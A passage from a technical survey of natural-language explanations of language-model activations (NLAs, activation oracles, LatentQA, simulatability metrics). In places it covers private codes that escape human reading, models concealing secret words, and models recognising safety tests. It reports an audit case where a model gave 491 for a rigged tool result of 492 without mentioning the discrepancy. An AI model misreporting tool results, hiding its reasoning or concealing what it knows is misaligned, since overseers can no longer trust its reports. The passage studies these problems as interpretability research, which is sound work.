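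Released NLAs show much less evidence of private codes. Denamganaï had an outside model reword explanations from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The typical rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as replacing the explanation with one for another conversation did, although about one rewording in twenty moved it more than 25% as far. Shuffling the words moved it 15% as far. A reconstructor swap by Audrey Anurin, which Denamganaï summarizes, gave a more mixed result. Explanations from one model's verbalizer still worked with another model's reconstructor, but the swap worsened reconstruction as much as undoing 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning would. Some of that loss could come from a private code and some from real differences between the models. A code that both NLAs had learned from similar warm-start summaries would survive the swap, so this test would not detect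 it.

Codes probably develop more easily in the toy stories than in real explanations. Each part of a toy story has only 8 to 20 possible values, so the reconstructor can learn a fixed meaning for each. Real explanations use a far larger vocabulary, and the reconstructor starts with a language model's knowledge of what the words mean.

### Changing the target model instead

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward rose, but a separate test of individual claims showed no improvement. The verbalizer had only learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted. In another experiment, choosing the most truthful of five explanations reduced the share of false claims only from 75% to 69%. This may explain why training struggles here, since GRPO can reinforce an accurate explanation only if the verbalizer sometimes writes one.

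The second remedy trained the target model to move its activations closer to their reconstructions, which it did by removing details from the activations. Newly trained probes could no longer recover content that earlier probes had recovered, so the information was gone, although the model predicted text as well as before.

The method that did work is called RECAP. It trains the target model to store chosen facts in a form that is easy to read. Small linear classifiers, called heads, try to predict those facts from the activation, and the target model trains on

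$$\mathcal L_{\text{text}}+w\,\mathcal L_{\text{heads}},$$

where the first term is its usual prediction loss, the second is the heads' error and $w$ sets the balance. The correct answers come from the text itself, so the model can't reduce the heads' error by discarding information.

In the toy world, this raised the prediction loss by only 0.001. New NLAs trained on the resulting models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in any of the five runs. For Mia's story, the explanation now contained "forest" and "compass", and changing either one lowered the score by about 0.33. The explanation still included a made-up ending, but the reconstruction no longer depended on it.

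The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on real text. The verbalizer had to name which of 64 chosen words had appeared recently. With RECAP, 44% of the words it named were correct, compared with 6% without it. But changing a named word noticeably affected the reconstruction 78% of the time, so at least a third of the named words were false and still affected the reconstruction. Probes identified the chosen words from the same activations much more reliably than the verbalizer did, and neither a larger reader nor a direct reward for truth closed this gap.

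RECAP also requires developers to decide in advance which facts matter. Its effect mostly disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the heads. It ensures only that a fact is present in the activation, not that the model uses it. For the bleach question, developers could train the model to store whether both words had appeared, but that wouldn't reveal whether the words caused the refusal.

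### Identifying an activation without describing it

One test of an explanation is whether it matches its own activation better than other explanations do. Chalnev's early version of the method picked the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Denamganaï reports that Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

Denamganaï separated the two questions, using the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader. The reconstructor turns each candidate explanation into a vector, and the test selects the candidate whose vector is closest to the real activation. This test should favor the NLA, because a human reader knows neither the real activation nor any habits that the verbalizer and reconstructor share. Over 40 conversations, the original explanation was selected over explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons.

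The second test compared each explanation with near-copies that contained one changed claim. In one conversation, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". The original won 60.2% of these comparisons, where guessing would win 50%. With only 35 conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the result is consistent with chance.

The geometry explains why a changed claim makes so little difference. The reconstruction typically misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost at right angles to the existing error. If the angle were exactly right, the new error would be

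$$\arccos(\cos 22^\circ\cdot\cos 1.6^\circ)\approx 22.06^\circ,$$

an increase of 0.06 degrees, which matches the measured average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim intact increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. A reward based on this error would therefore favor a false claim in familiar wording over a true one in unfamiliar wording.

The 60.2% figure depends on the questionable assumption, which Denamganaï states openly, that the original explanation is true. If the user had never asked about trademarks either, both versions would be false and there would be no right answer. If only one in five of the changed claims was true before the change, a reader who always recognized a true claim and guessed when both versions were false would score $0.2+0.8\times0.5=0.6$. Other studies find so few true claims for this target model that this possibility is hard to dismiss.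 The result could mean that the reconstructor is insensitive to truth, that the explanations were mostly wrong already, or both, and none of these would help someone who relied on individual claims.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* states the philosophical version of this objection in its title. Identifying something only requires singling it out, which a false description can do. If someone asks about "the doctor at number 12", a neighbor will know who they mean even if the woman who lives there is a nurse. An explanation must also be right about what it describes. Šekrst and Geld cite Daniel Dennett's heterophenomenology, a method that treats people's reports about their own minds as data to explain, without assuming that they are correct. On that approach, an NLA's statement that the model "suspects a test" is evidence about the activation. A low reconstruction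 error doesn't show whether the model has anything like a suspicion.

### Whether training makes explanations less accurate

If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, further training should make explanations more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this effect but found that the rate of false claims was substantial at the start and stayed roughly flat. They take this as a sign that reinforcement learning probably doesn't encourage confabulation directly.

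Later studies found that accuracy fell. In Zhang and Turner's normal run, the share of true claims dropped from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model. A judge model marked each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported by the source text. Unsupported claims and writing defects both increased on all three models as FVE rose. An index combining the two had correlations with FVE of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90, respectively. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two quantities that rise steadily over a training run will be strongly correlated.

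Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement:

- **The target models.** Anthropic studied Claude models, while the later studies used models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The verbalizer is a copy of the target, so a weaker target also means a weaker writer.
- **The length of explanations.** Anthropic's explanations run to about 500 tokens, while both later studies allowed 150. With less space, details that help reconstruction may displace accurate but less useful statements sooner.
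- **The warm start.** Lek and colleagues used summaries by a Qwen model instead of Claude, and Zhang and Turner used fewer documents and shorter summaries than Anthropic.
- **The judging.** Lek and colleagues left out predictions about future text and counted every unsupported claim as a failure. Zhang and Turner's judge gave partial credit and scored nonsense as zero. Declining writing quality could therefore lower their truth score even if the explanations contained no new inventions.

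No study has varied these factors one at a time. The safest conclusion is that, after a normal warm start, standard training has not made NLA explanations more accurate in any reported run, and has probably made them less accurate on small open models. In Zhang and Turner's run with the false warm start, the share of true claims rose, but only from 0.08% to 0.7%.

Explanations did become more informative over the same period. Lek and colleagues wrote questions that two similar texts would answer differently, such as who lent the book in "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A separate language model then answered each question using either the explanation of the right text or the explanation of the other one. After the warm start, the model gave the correct answer about two to three times as much probability with the right explanation as with the other one, on a geometric average.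 After a few hundred updates, the ratio was about three to eleven. The model had never trained with the verbalizer, so a private code between them can't account for the gain.

One of their examples shows how an explanation can be both informative and false. The source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gives his "actual full name" as Kristopher Ellis, then his last name as Scott Gellell, then his full name as Tracy Ellzell. Every name is wrong, but an auditor could still tell from the explanation that the model was processing text that had just revealed someone's real name.

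### Rewarding more than the average

Lek and colleagues also found a limitation in the reward itself: it can ignore useful information even if the reconstructor is perfect. Suppose an activation has only two dimensions and is equally likely to point right, left, up or down:

$$(1,0),\quad(-1,0),\quad(0,1),\quad(0,-1).$$

An explanation says that the activation is horizontal. This is true and rules out half of the possibilities, so it carries one bit of information. The reconstructor must still guess a single vector $u$ of length 1. For an activation $h$ of length 1, the squared error is $2-2\,h\cdot u$. If $\mu$ is the average of the activations that remain possible, the expected error is $2-2\,\mu\cdot u$, and its lowest possible value is

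$$2-2\|\mu\|.$$

Without the explanation, the four directions cancel out, so $\mu=0$ and the lowest expected error is 2. The explanation leaves only right and left, which also cancel out, so the error is still 2. The verbalizer gets no reward for this explanation, although it is true and informative, because it doesn't change the average.

The alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, $x=ah+b\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $a^2+b^2=1$. Suppose the activation points right, the noise level is $b/a=0.6$, and the noisy copy divided by $a$ is $(0.55,0.5)$, which is almost as close to up as to right. Without the explanation, the best estimate is a compromise at about $(0.48,0.41)$, with a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down, so the best estimate becomes $(0.91,0)$, the error falls to 0.008,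 and the explanation now earns a reward.

A single noise level would not work well. With very little noise, the copy already reveals the activation and the explanation is unnecessary. With nothing but noise, the task becomes ordinary reconstruction again. The reward therefore adds up the errors over a wide range of levels:

$$R(h,z)=-\frac12\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb E_\epsilon\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda,z)\|^2\,d\lambda$$

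Here $\lambda=\log(a^2/b^2)$ measures how much signal remains in the copy, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, from which it can calculate the activation. Up to a term that doesn't depend on the explanation, $R$ is a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the text. $R$ serves the same purpose as squared error in the information bound, but it lets the receiver represent several separate possibilities instead of one average. In the example, "horizontal" raises the expected reward by about $\log 2$, which is the full bit.

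The rest of the recipe stays close to the original, with a warm start, group comparisons and a KL penalty. Lek and colleagues compared the two methods on the same three target models:

| Target model | Training | Accuracy on questions about the text | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
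| Gemma 3 12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

A separate language model answered the questions using only the explanations, and did about equally well with both methods. It also chose the true continuation of a text about equally well with both. When it predicted whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, it did slightly better with Flow-NLA's explanations for Gemma and slightly worse with them for the other two models.

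Flow-NLA mainly prevented accuracy from getting worse. Its share of unsupported claims stayed near or below the level after the warm start, while the share rose under standard training. Between 61% and 73% of its claims were still unsupported or contradicted, since its reward, like the standard one, never compares a claim with the source text. It's also unclear why the new reward reduces confabulation, because the four-direction example shows how standard training can miss useful information but not why it would add false details. The training differed in other ways too, including the reconstructor's warm start and the use of a slowly changing copy of the reconstructor to score explanations, so Lek and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the whole improvement to the reward.

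### Reading explanations for themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed NLAs, advise readers to look for themes rather than believe every claim. They also suggest giving more weight to specific claims that recur across tokens and using other methods to check any findings. An explanation read this way only has to suggest a good hypothesis, which it can do even if every name in it is wrong.

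Comparing groups of explanations can also be informative when many individual claims are false. To find out whether Opus 4.6 recognizes safety tests without saying so, the team counted the transcripts in which at least one of 50 sampled explanations mentioned a test. This happened in 4% of ordinary coding sessions (two sessions, both about designing evaluations). The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its written output. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. If the verbalizer invented references to testing at random, they should appear about equally often in every group, so random invention would not explain the differences. However, a verbalizer that recognized the style of a benchmark question and guessed the rest could produce a similar pattern.

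This defense is limited because the accuracy figures all come from claims about the source text, which anyone with the transcript can check, whereas an auditor mostly wants to know what the model believes, plans or intends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues analyze only claims about the text, Lek and colleagues exclude claims about hidden computation, and Denamganaï tests only claims that can be checked against the conversation. Nobody has measured whether claims about the model's thinking are more or less accurate than claims about the text.

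A case from the audit of Opus 4.6 shows both the value and the limits of reading for themes. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. It reported 491 as the result and didn't mention the discrepancy. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph, which estimates how much individual SAE features contribute to an output, supported this account. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers interpreted this as the model registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. The graph evidence they describe concerns the arithmetic, so that interpretation still rests on the explanations.

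## Training on reference answers

An explainer trained on reference answers learns to reproduce them from an activation and a question. The answers are supplied before training begins and may come from a person, another language model or an experiment on the target model. Because these answers fix what the explainer's words mean, the words keep their ordinary meaning. The two halves of an NLA have no such outside reference, so they can drift into a private code. But an explainer trained on reference answers can only learn to report what the source of those answers contained.

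### Where a label comes from

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a language model, the explainer, to answer open-ended questions about a target model's activations. Many of their training conversations start with a system prompt, an instruction before the user's message that gives the assistant a personality or a constraint. Suppose the system prompt tells the assistant to talk like a pirate and the user then asks what to cook for dinner. The target model processes both, but the explainer receives only the activations from the user's message. The question is "How will the assistant speak?" and the reference answer is "Like a pirate." The user's message doesn't mention pirates, so the explainer has to detect the instruction's effect on the later activations.

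The reference answer comes from OpenAI's o1 model, which generated the dataset. o1 saw the instruction but not the activation, so its answer is true of the prompt, and using it as a training label assumes that the activation contains the same fact. In the bleach example, a label writer who saw only the message and the refusal would presumably give the safety reason, and the explainer would learn to give it too.

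Training minimizes the cross-entropy

$$-\mathbb E\big[\log p_\phi(a\mid h,q)\big],$$

where $a$ is the reference answer, $h$ the activations and $q$ the question. The loss is lowest when the explainer's probabilities match how often each answer is correct, given what the activations and the question reveal. If the activations don't reveal the answer, the best policy is to guess at the right rates. Suppose that 40% of the answers about tone are "formal", 30% are "cheerful" and 30% are "like a pirate". An explainer that can't detect the tone does best by assigning exactly these probabilities, for a loss of 1.09. If it instead put half of its probability on "I can't tell", which never occurs among the labels, its loss would rise by $\log 2$, or 0.69. Training thus penalizes admissions of ignorance and rewards fluent guesses.

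The example also shows that an explainer can reach a low loss using the question $q$ alone. Only its improvement over the best guess from $q$ measures what it gets from the activations.

### Activation oracles

In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, trained activation oracles on a broader mixture of about a million examples. They kept the LatentQA questions and added seven yes/no classification tasks, such as judging whether a movie review is positive. About 60% of the examples were context prediction, in which the oracle receives the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and must predict up to 20 tokens that come before or after them. These labels come from the text itself, so their number is unlimited.

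Like an NLA's verbalizer, the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model with placeholders in its prompt. But instead of replacing a placeholder's embedding, the method waits until after the second layer and adds the activation $v$ to the placeholder's own activation $h$, scaled to the same length:

$$h' = h+\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with hidden knowledge. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to hint at a secret word without using it. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, yet it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. The gain was smaller on models that secretly followed encoded instructions, at 59% against 52%. The full training mixture gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and test.

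### Answers through a list of concepts

An oracle doesn't show what information its answer is based on. Predictive Concept Decoders (Huang et al., 2025) force the information through a sparse bottleneck. An SAE-like encoder turns the activations into a short list of active concepts. A language model decoder then receives the list and a question, but not the activations. The pair is trained first to predict text and then to answer questions.

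The list of active concepts makes some errors visible. If the decoder answers that the user mentioned poison, but no active concept relates to poison, the answer probably came from the question or the decoder's general knowledge. But this check relies on the concepts' names, which, like those of SAE features, come from a separate labeling step. The encoder and decoder could also learn to use the concepts as a code that only they can interpret, because the reference answers fix only the meaning of the decoder's words.

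### Labels from experiments

A label can also come from an experiment on the target model, in which case it can contain facts that no reader of the prompt would know. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained explainers on three kinds of question:

- **What makes a feature fire?** The labels are existing descriptions of SAE features, chosen for how well they predict when the feature fires.
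- **What happens if an activation changes?** The target model processes "Paris is the capital of", but with some of its activations replaced by those from "Rome is the capital of". The label records whether its answer changes, and to what.
- **What happens if part of the input disappears?** The target model answers a multiple-choice question with and without a line such as "Hint: B". The label records whether removing the hint changes the answer, and to what.

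In the bleach example, the third kind of label could record that the model answers instead of refusing when the word "ammonia" is removed. An explainer trained on many such labels could learn to report the effects of the keyword rule, even if every human reader of the conversation would have given safety as the reason for the refusal.

The main hypothesis was that a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can. For the two kinds of intervention, the share of answers about Qwen3-8B that were exactly right supports it:

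| Intervention on Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B explains | Llama-3.1-8B explains | Qwen3-8B without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing activations | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B explained its own activations better than Qwen3-8B or the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did. On descriptions of whole activations, it scored 49.7 out of 100, compared with at most 33.8 for Llama-3.1-70B and 21.1 for Qwen3-8B. But the older Llama-3-8B scored 49.3, practically the same as the target itself. Having activations similar to the target's seems to help, and a closely related model has those too.

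The inserted activation may contribute little. When Li, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict the effects of replacing activations without giving it the replacement activation, the share of exact answers fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, which is still higher than Llama's score with the activation. Most of the advantage here must therefore come from something else, probably because a copy of the target processes the same text in much the same way. In the hint experiment, the explainer receives no activation, and it could work out its answer by running something close to the target's own computation on the question. This is a kind of privileged access, but it differs from reading an internal state.

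Experimental labels also have faults. The team examined 100 feature descriptions that a judge model had given the lowest score, and attributed only about 27% of them to unexplained mistakes by the explainer. In more than 40%, the reference label was wrong or ambiguous. For example, one feature fires on phrases such as "rather than", but its label refers to technical terms about computation. The explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts. An explainer can therefore be more accurate than some of its labels when most of the others are sound, but the score then counts its correct description as an error.

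### Explanations that follow changed behavior

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that, under certain conditions, a model's explanations stay up to date as training changes the model. This is surprising because the experimental labels used in training describe the model as it was before training.

They first recorded how Qwen3-8B answered questions with and without a cue, such as a hint, and turned the results into labels like "the response would change to B". They then trained the same model on these fixed labels, with a second term that keeps its answers close to the original ones:

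$$\mathbb E\big[-\log p(e\mid q)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_0(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x))\big].$$

Here $e$ is the label, $p_0$ the original model and $p$ the model in training. The KL term applies to the model's behavior, not to the wording of its explanations. It reduced the drift in behavior but did not eliminate it, so for some questions the label no longer described what the model did. In those cases, the explanation agreed with the new behavior 79% of the time when the cue was a hint in a multiple-choice question, 82% when it was a change in how the prompt framed the story in a Reddit post the model was judging morally, and 63% when it was the user's stated role in a refusal task. Without the KL term, the explanations matched the old behavior better than the new.

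One possible reason is that the new behavior is easier to predict. To check this, the team trained a fresh copy of the original model on labels that described the new behavior. The copy matched 78.5% of them, no better than the first model had matched the old labels. By comparison, the first model described its own new behavior correctly about 88% of the time.

A better explanation is that the model reuses the computation that produces its answers when it reports on them. With the KL term, the model's answers with and without the hint both matched the original model's on about 86% of questions during training. A model that always reported its current behavior would therefore have matched at least that share of the labels, without learning separately how the original model behaved. Without the KL term, the figure fell to about 54%, so always reporting current behavior would have worked much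 less well. Results from swapping activations between pairs of questions are consistent with this account. Guo and colleagues found that swaps that changed the model's answer also tended to change its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the KL term and 0.20 in the original model.

The effect extends to behavior the labels never covered. The team taught the model answers to nonsense questions about topics such as "pseudoalloy microphases", without explanations. The model then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from those questions 90.5% of the time. Labels from another model also worked. Llama's labels agree with Qwen's on only 53% of examples, but a Qwen model trained on Llama's labels still described itself better than it described Llama or the original Qwen. Its accuracy about itself did drop, from 88% to 69%.

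The paper acknowledges that agreement between labels and current behavior can't fully explain the model's advantage for its own behavior. Higher learning rates made the model drift further from its labels, yet the advantage grew. When training updated only small add-on matrices (low-rank adapters), the advantage disappeared below a certain adapter size, even though the behavior still drifted.

The explanations are also narrow. Each question names the cue, so the model only has to predict what happens without it. For the bleach refusal, an auditor would already have to suspect the word "ammonia" to ask about it.

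### Recovering the text and drawing on other knowledge

The strongest objection to oracles is that they may need nothing from the activation except the input text. An oracle could recover the text and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion, or it could answer from what it had already learned as a language model. In either case, a chatbot could have given the same correct answer from the transcript.

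Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on a benchmark used in earlier work, with questions such as what currency is used in a country the input mentions. An explainer trained on LatentQA reached an average accuracy of 64% from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The same model without that training, given only the input text, also reached 64%. The team then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from activations and gave its imperfect reconstructions to the model without LatentQA training, which again averaged 64%. Such questions therefore can't show whether an explainer gets any information from the activations beyond what is in the input text.

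They therefore taught target models facts about invented people and gave them only a person's name as input. When the facts followed stereotypes, so that the name hinted at the country, the LatentQA explainer named the right country 72% of the time. After they shuffled the facts among the people, it was right 3% of the time, and with made-up countries and foods it was never right. More worryingly, when the explainer had learned the made-up facts and the target model had not, the explainer still gave those facts for 12% to 45% of questions, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list, but the made-up names in its answers could only have come from the explainer.

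Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with activation oracles, which had never trained on the invented people. Accuracy was 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. On open models it was about 14%, compared with 5% for models without oracle training. Neither the text nor the oracle's own knowledge can easily explain this gain. It is modest, though, and the facts may have been hard to find. The target models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but were near chance on yes/no versions.

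In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the released oracles on tasks closer to safety work. In their cleanest test, they gave Qwen3-32B a math problem that was either complete or missing a necessary number. They collected 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that could occur in its reasoning about either version. Each fragment's tokens were the same for both versions, but the model's state should have differed. The oracle gave both versions the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing.

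They also changed an earlier step in the model's reasoning while keeping the tokens whose activations the oracle read the same. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens. On topics that the Chinese government censors, an oracle given no activations sometimes revealed more than one that received them. Oracle training had apparently weakened the model's reluctance to discuss these topics, so the answers contained the oracle's own knowledge.

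### Replies and better controls

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that some of the poor results come from how people score the answers. Qwen-based oracles often answer "No" to every yes/no question. On one test for sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But its probability of "Yes" was usually higher when "Yes" was correct, with an AUC of 0.83. AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scoring doesn't explain all of the earlier poor results, because Jakkli and colleagues also measured AUC and found 0.60 for sycophancy and 0.55 for predicting which of two answers was coming. The two teams used different tasks, and Jakkli and colleagues used a larger target model.

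The amount of input also matters. When Bauer and colleagues asked the oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The latter score was higher than the target model's when it read the full text.

The best evidence against pure text inversion comes from tests where the text is the same but the correct answer differs. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of four models to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". They gave the copies identical prompts and passed the activations to NLA verbalizers trained on the original models. Explanations named the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the prompts were identical, the verbalizer could only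 have told the copies apart from their activations. This result concerns NLAs, but much the same reasoning applies to the oracles' success with secret words. However, a model trained to keep hinting at one word probably represents that word strongly, while a passing doubt about a math problem may be represented much more weakly.

The model an oracle is built from can also prevent it from reporting information. The main finding of *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) is that an oracle built on a secret-keeping model rarely recovers that model's secret word. A copy of the target may have the most similar activations, but it can also inherit the target's training to conceal. The paper includes a control in which models with different secrets all produce the same neutral text.

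### The question and its cues

An oracle relies on the question when the activation doesn't help, so the question's wording affects the answer. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of each question for their secret-keeping tests and reported the one that did better on validation prompts, so a user who tried only one wording could get worse results. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) sorts wrong answers by where their words came from. When asked for a secret word, some oracles answered "secret" or "word", copied from the question. Others answered "password", which appeared in the target model's prompt.

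The probability the oracle assigned to its answer predicted correctness fairly well for Gemma-3-27B (AUC 0.91) but poorly for Gemma-2-9B (0.67). Repeated sampling is another check. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% by keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, though this discarded about four fifths of the items. Like the search for recurring claims in NLA explanations, repeated sampling can't detect an error that the oracle makes every time, such as always answering "No".

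Better labels address the cause more directly. Bauer and colleagues argue that many LatentQA answers are hard to retrieve from the activations, so training on them may teach the oracle to guess. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that could not be answered from the text of the first part, but plausibly could be from its activations. Replacing only the LatentQA data with these questions raised the overall score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is guessing. Several further changes raised it to 0.435. However, Sonnet still has to judge whether the activations contain the answers, and it sees only text.

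They also expect NLA training to be a better starting point for oracles than predicting nearby tokens, because it begins from text that has to describe the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have already fine-tuned an NLA to answer questions, but they used LatentQA, whose labels could encourage the same guessing.

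## Training explanations to predict behavior

Reference answers cover only questions chosen before training. A behavior prediction objective lets the explainer write anything that helps a receiver predict the target model's response to another input. In most work on this objective, the target model explains its own answers.

### Simulatability and uplift

Simulatability is how well a receiver can predict the target model's behavior with the explanation in hand. High accuracy can mean that the explanation is good or that the behavior was easy to guess, so researchers also test the receiver without the explanation. In both conditions, it sees the original input, the target's answer and the new input. The uplift is the difference in accuracy:

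$$\text{uplift}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

A receiver that is already right 95% of the time can't improve by more than 5 points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the uplift by the largest possible improvement. They call the result the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

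Suppose a receiver must predict how the bleach model will respond to 100 new messages that mention household chemicals. Without an explanation, it predicts 70 of the responses correctly. With the keyword rule, it gets 94 right, for an uplift of 24 points and an NSG of 24/30 = 0.8. With the safety reason, it predicts that the model will answer harmless messages such as the crossword clue, and it gets only 64 right, for an uplift of −6 points and an NSG of −0.2.

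Normalizing makes it easier to compare tests of different difficulty. An uplift of 6 points gives an NSG of 0.15 if the receiver starts at 60% accuracy and 0.6 if it starts at 90%. But normalizing also magnifies noise when the receiver starts near 100%. If it starts at 98%, one more correct prediction in 100 raises the NSG by 0.5.

Mayne and colleagues measured NSG for 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model made yes/no judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease, about records from seven datasets and explained each judgment. The new input was usually another real record that differed from the first in at most two features. Five language models served as receivers. Every model's explanations helped on average, with an uplift of 3.8 to 10.8 points and an NSG of 0.11 to 0.37.

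An NSG of 1 was impossible because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. A receiver that always predicted the most likely answer of Qwen3-32B, one of the open models, would have reached 0.78. The measured value was 0.36, so inconsistent answers account for only part of the shortfall.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Early studies asked the receiver to predict the target's output on the same input that the explanation was about. An explanation that begins "The model refused because" lets the receiver predict correctly, whatever reason follows. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls this leakage, and estimates that human explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time on a set of commonsense questions and 97% of the time on a set of sentence pairs, where the task is to say whether one sentence implies the other.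 A good reason for an answer usually implies the answer, so leakage is not a fault in itself, but it hides whether the reason helped the receiver predict the output.

Their adjusted measure, LAS, first gives the receiver the explanation without the input. If the receiver can still name the output, the explanation leaks. LAS then computes the uplift separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and averages the two with equal weight:

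$$\mathrm{LAS}=\tfrac12\left(\text{uplift}_{\text{leaking}}+\text{uplift}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Here is an invented example with 100 explanations:

| Explanations | Number | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | 25 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 15 | 12 | −15 points |

The ordinary uplift is 17 points, because the receiver goes from 75 correct predictions to 92. LAS is only 5 points, because the explanations that don't give away the answer mislead the receiver. Hase and colleagues found a real case of this on the sentence pairs, where the receiver was right 93.7% of the time with one model's explanations, but LAS was −15.8 points. LAS stops a large leaking group from outweighing everything else, but it doesn't remove the benefit of leakage, since explanations in the leaking group still give the receiver the answer.

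Hase and colleagues also tried training on this idea. For an input $x$, an output $\hat y$ and an explanation $e$, their reward was

$$r=\alpha\,p(\hat y\mid x,e)-(1-\alpha)\,p(\hat y\mid e),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the receiver gives to the target's output. The explainer gains when the receiver succeeds with both the input and the explanation, and loses when the explanation alone is enough. Training with a differentiable approximation reduced leakage from 86% to 75% in one case, but only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant. The reinforcement learning version was unstable. The receiver also trained jointly with the explainer, and Hase and colleagues warn that this can make wording drift away from how people would understand it.

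A simpler remedy is to ask about a different input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that says eagles can fly because "all birds can fly". A receiver should infer that the model would also say penguins can fly. An explanation that only restated the answer about eagles wouldn't be enough to predict the answer about penguins.

GPT-4 once said that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people in a Muslim-majority country don't commonly eat pork. When asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it said no. The explanation was factually reasonable, but it misled anyone who used it to predict GPT-4's other answers.

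Chen and colleagues define precision as the share of new questions on which the receiver's inference matches the model's answer. They leave out questions about which the explanation implies nothing, so an explanation can be precise by implying very little. They account for this with a second measure, generality, which is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions that the explanation settles. The explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes/no questions.

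Changing the input only partly solves the leakage problem. If a model tends to give the same answer to related questions, repeating its original answer is still a good strategy. Precision isn't compared with a baseline in which the receiver doesn't see the explanation, so it can't show how much of the 80% comes from such guesses. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) note that people may also predict a model's answers from their knowledge of the world instead of from the explanation. A baseline receiver has the same knowledge, so measuring uplift largely corrects for both problems.

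### From prediction to cause

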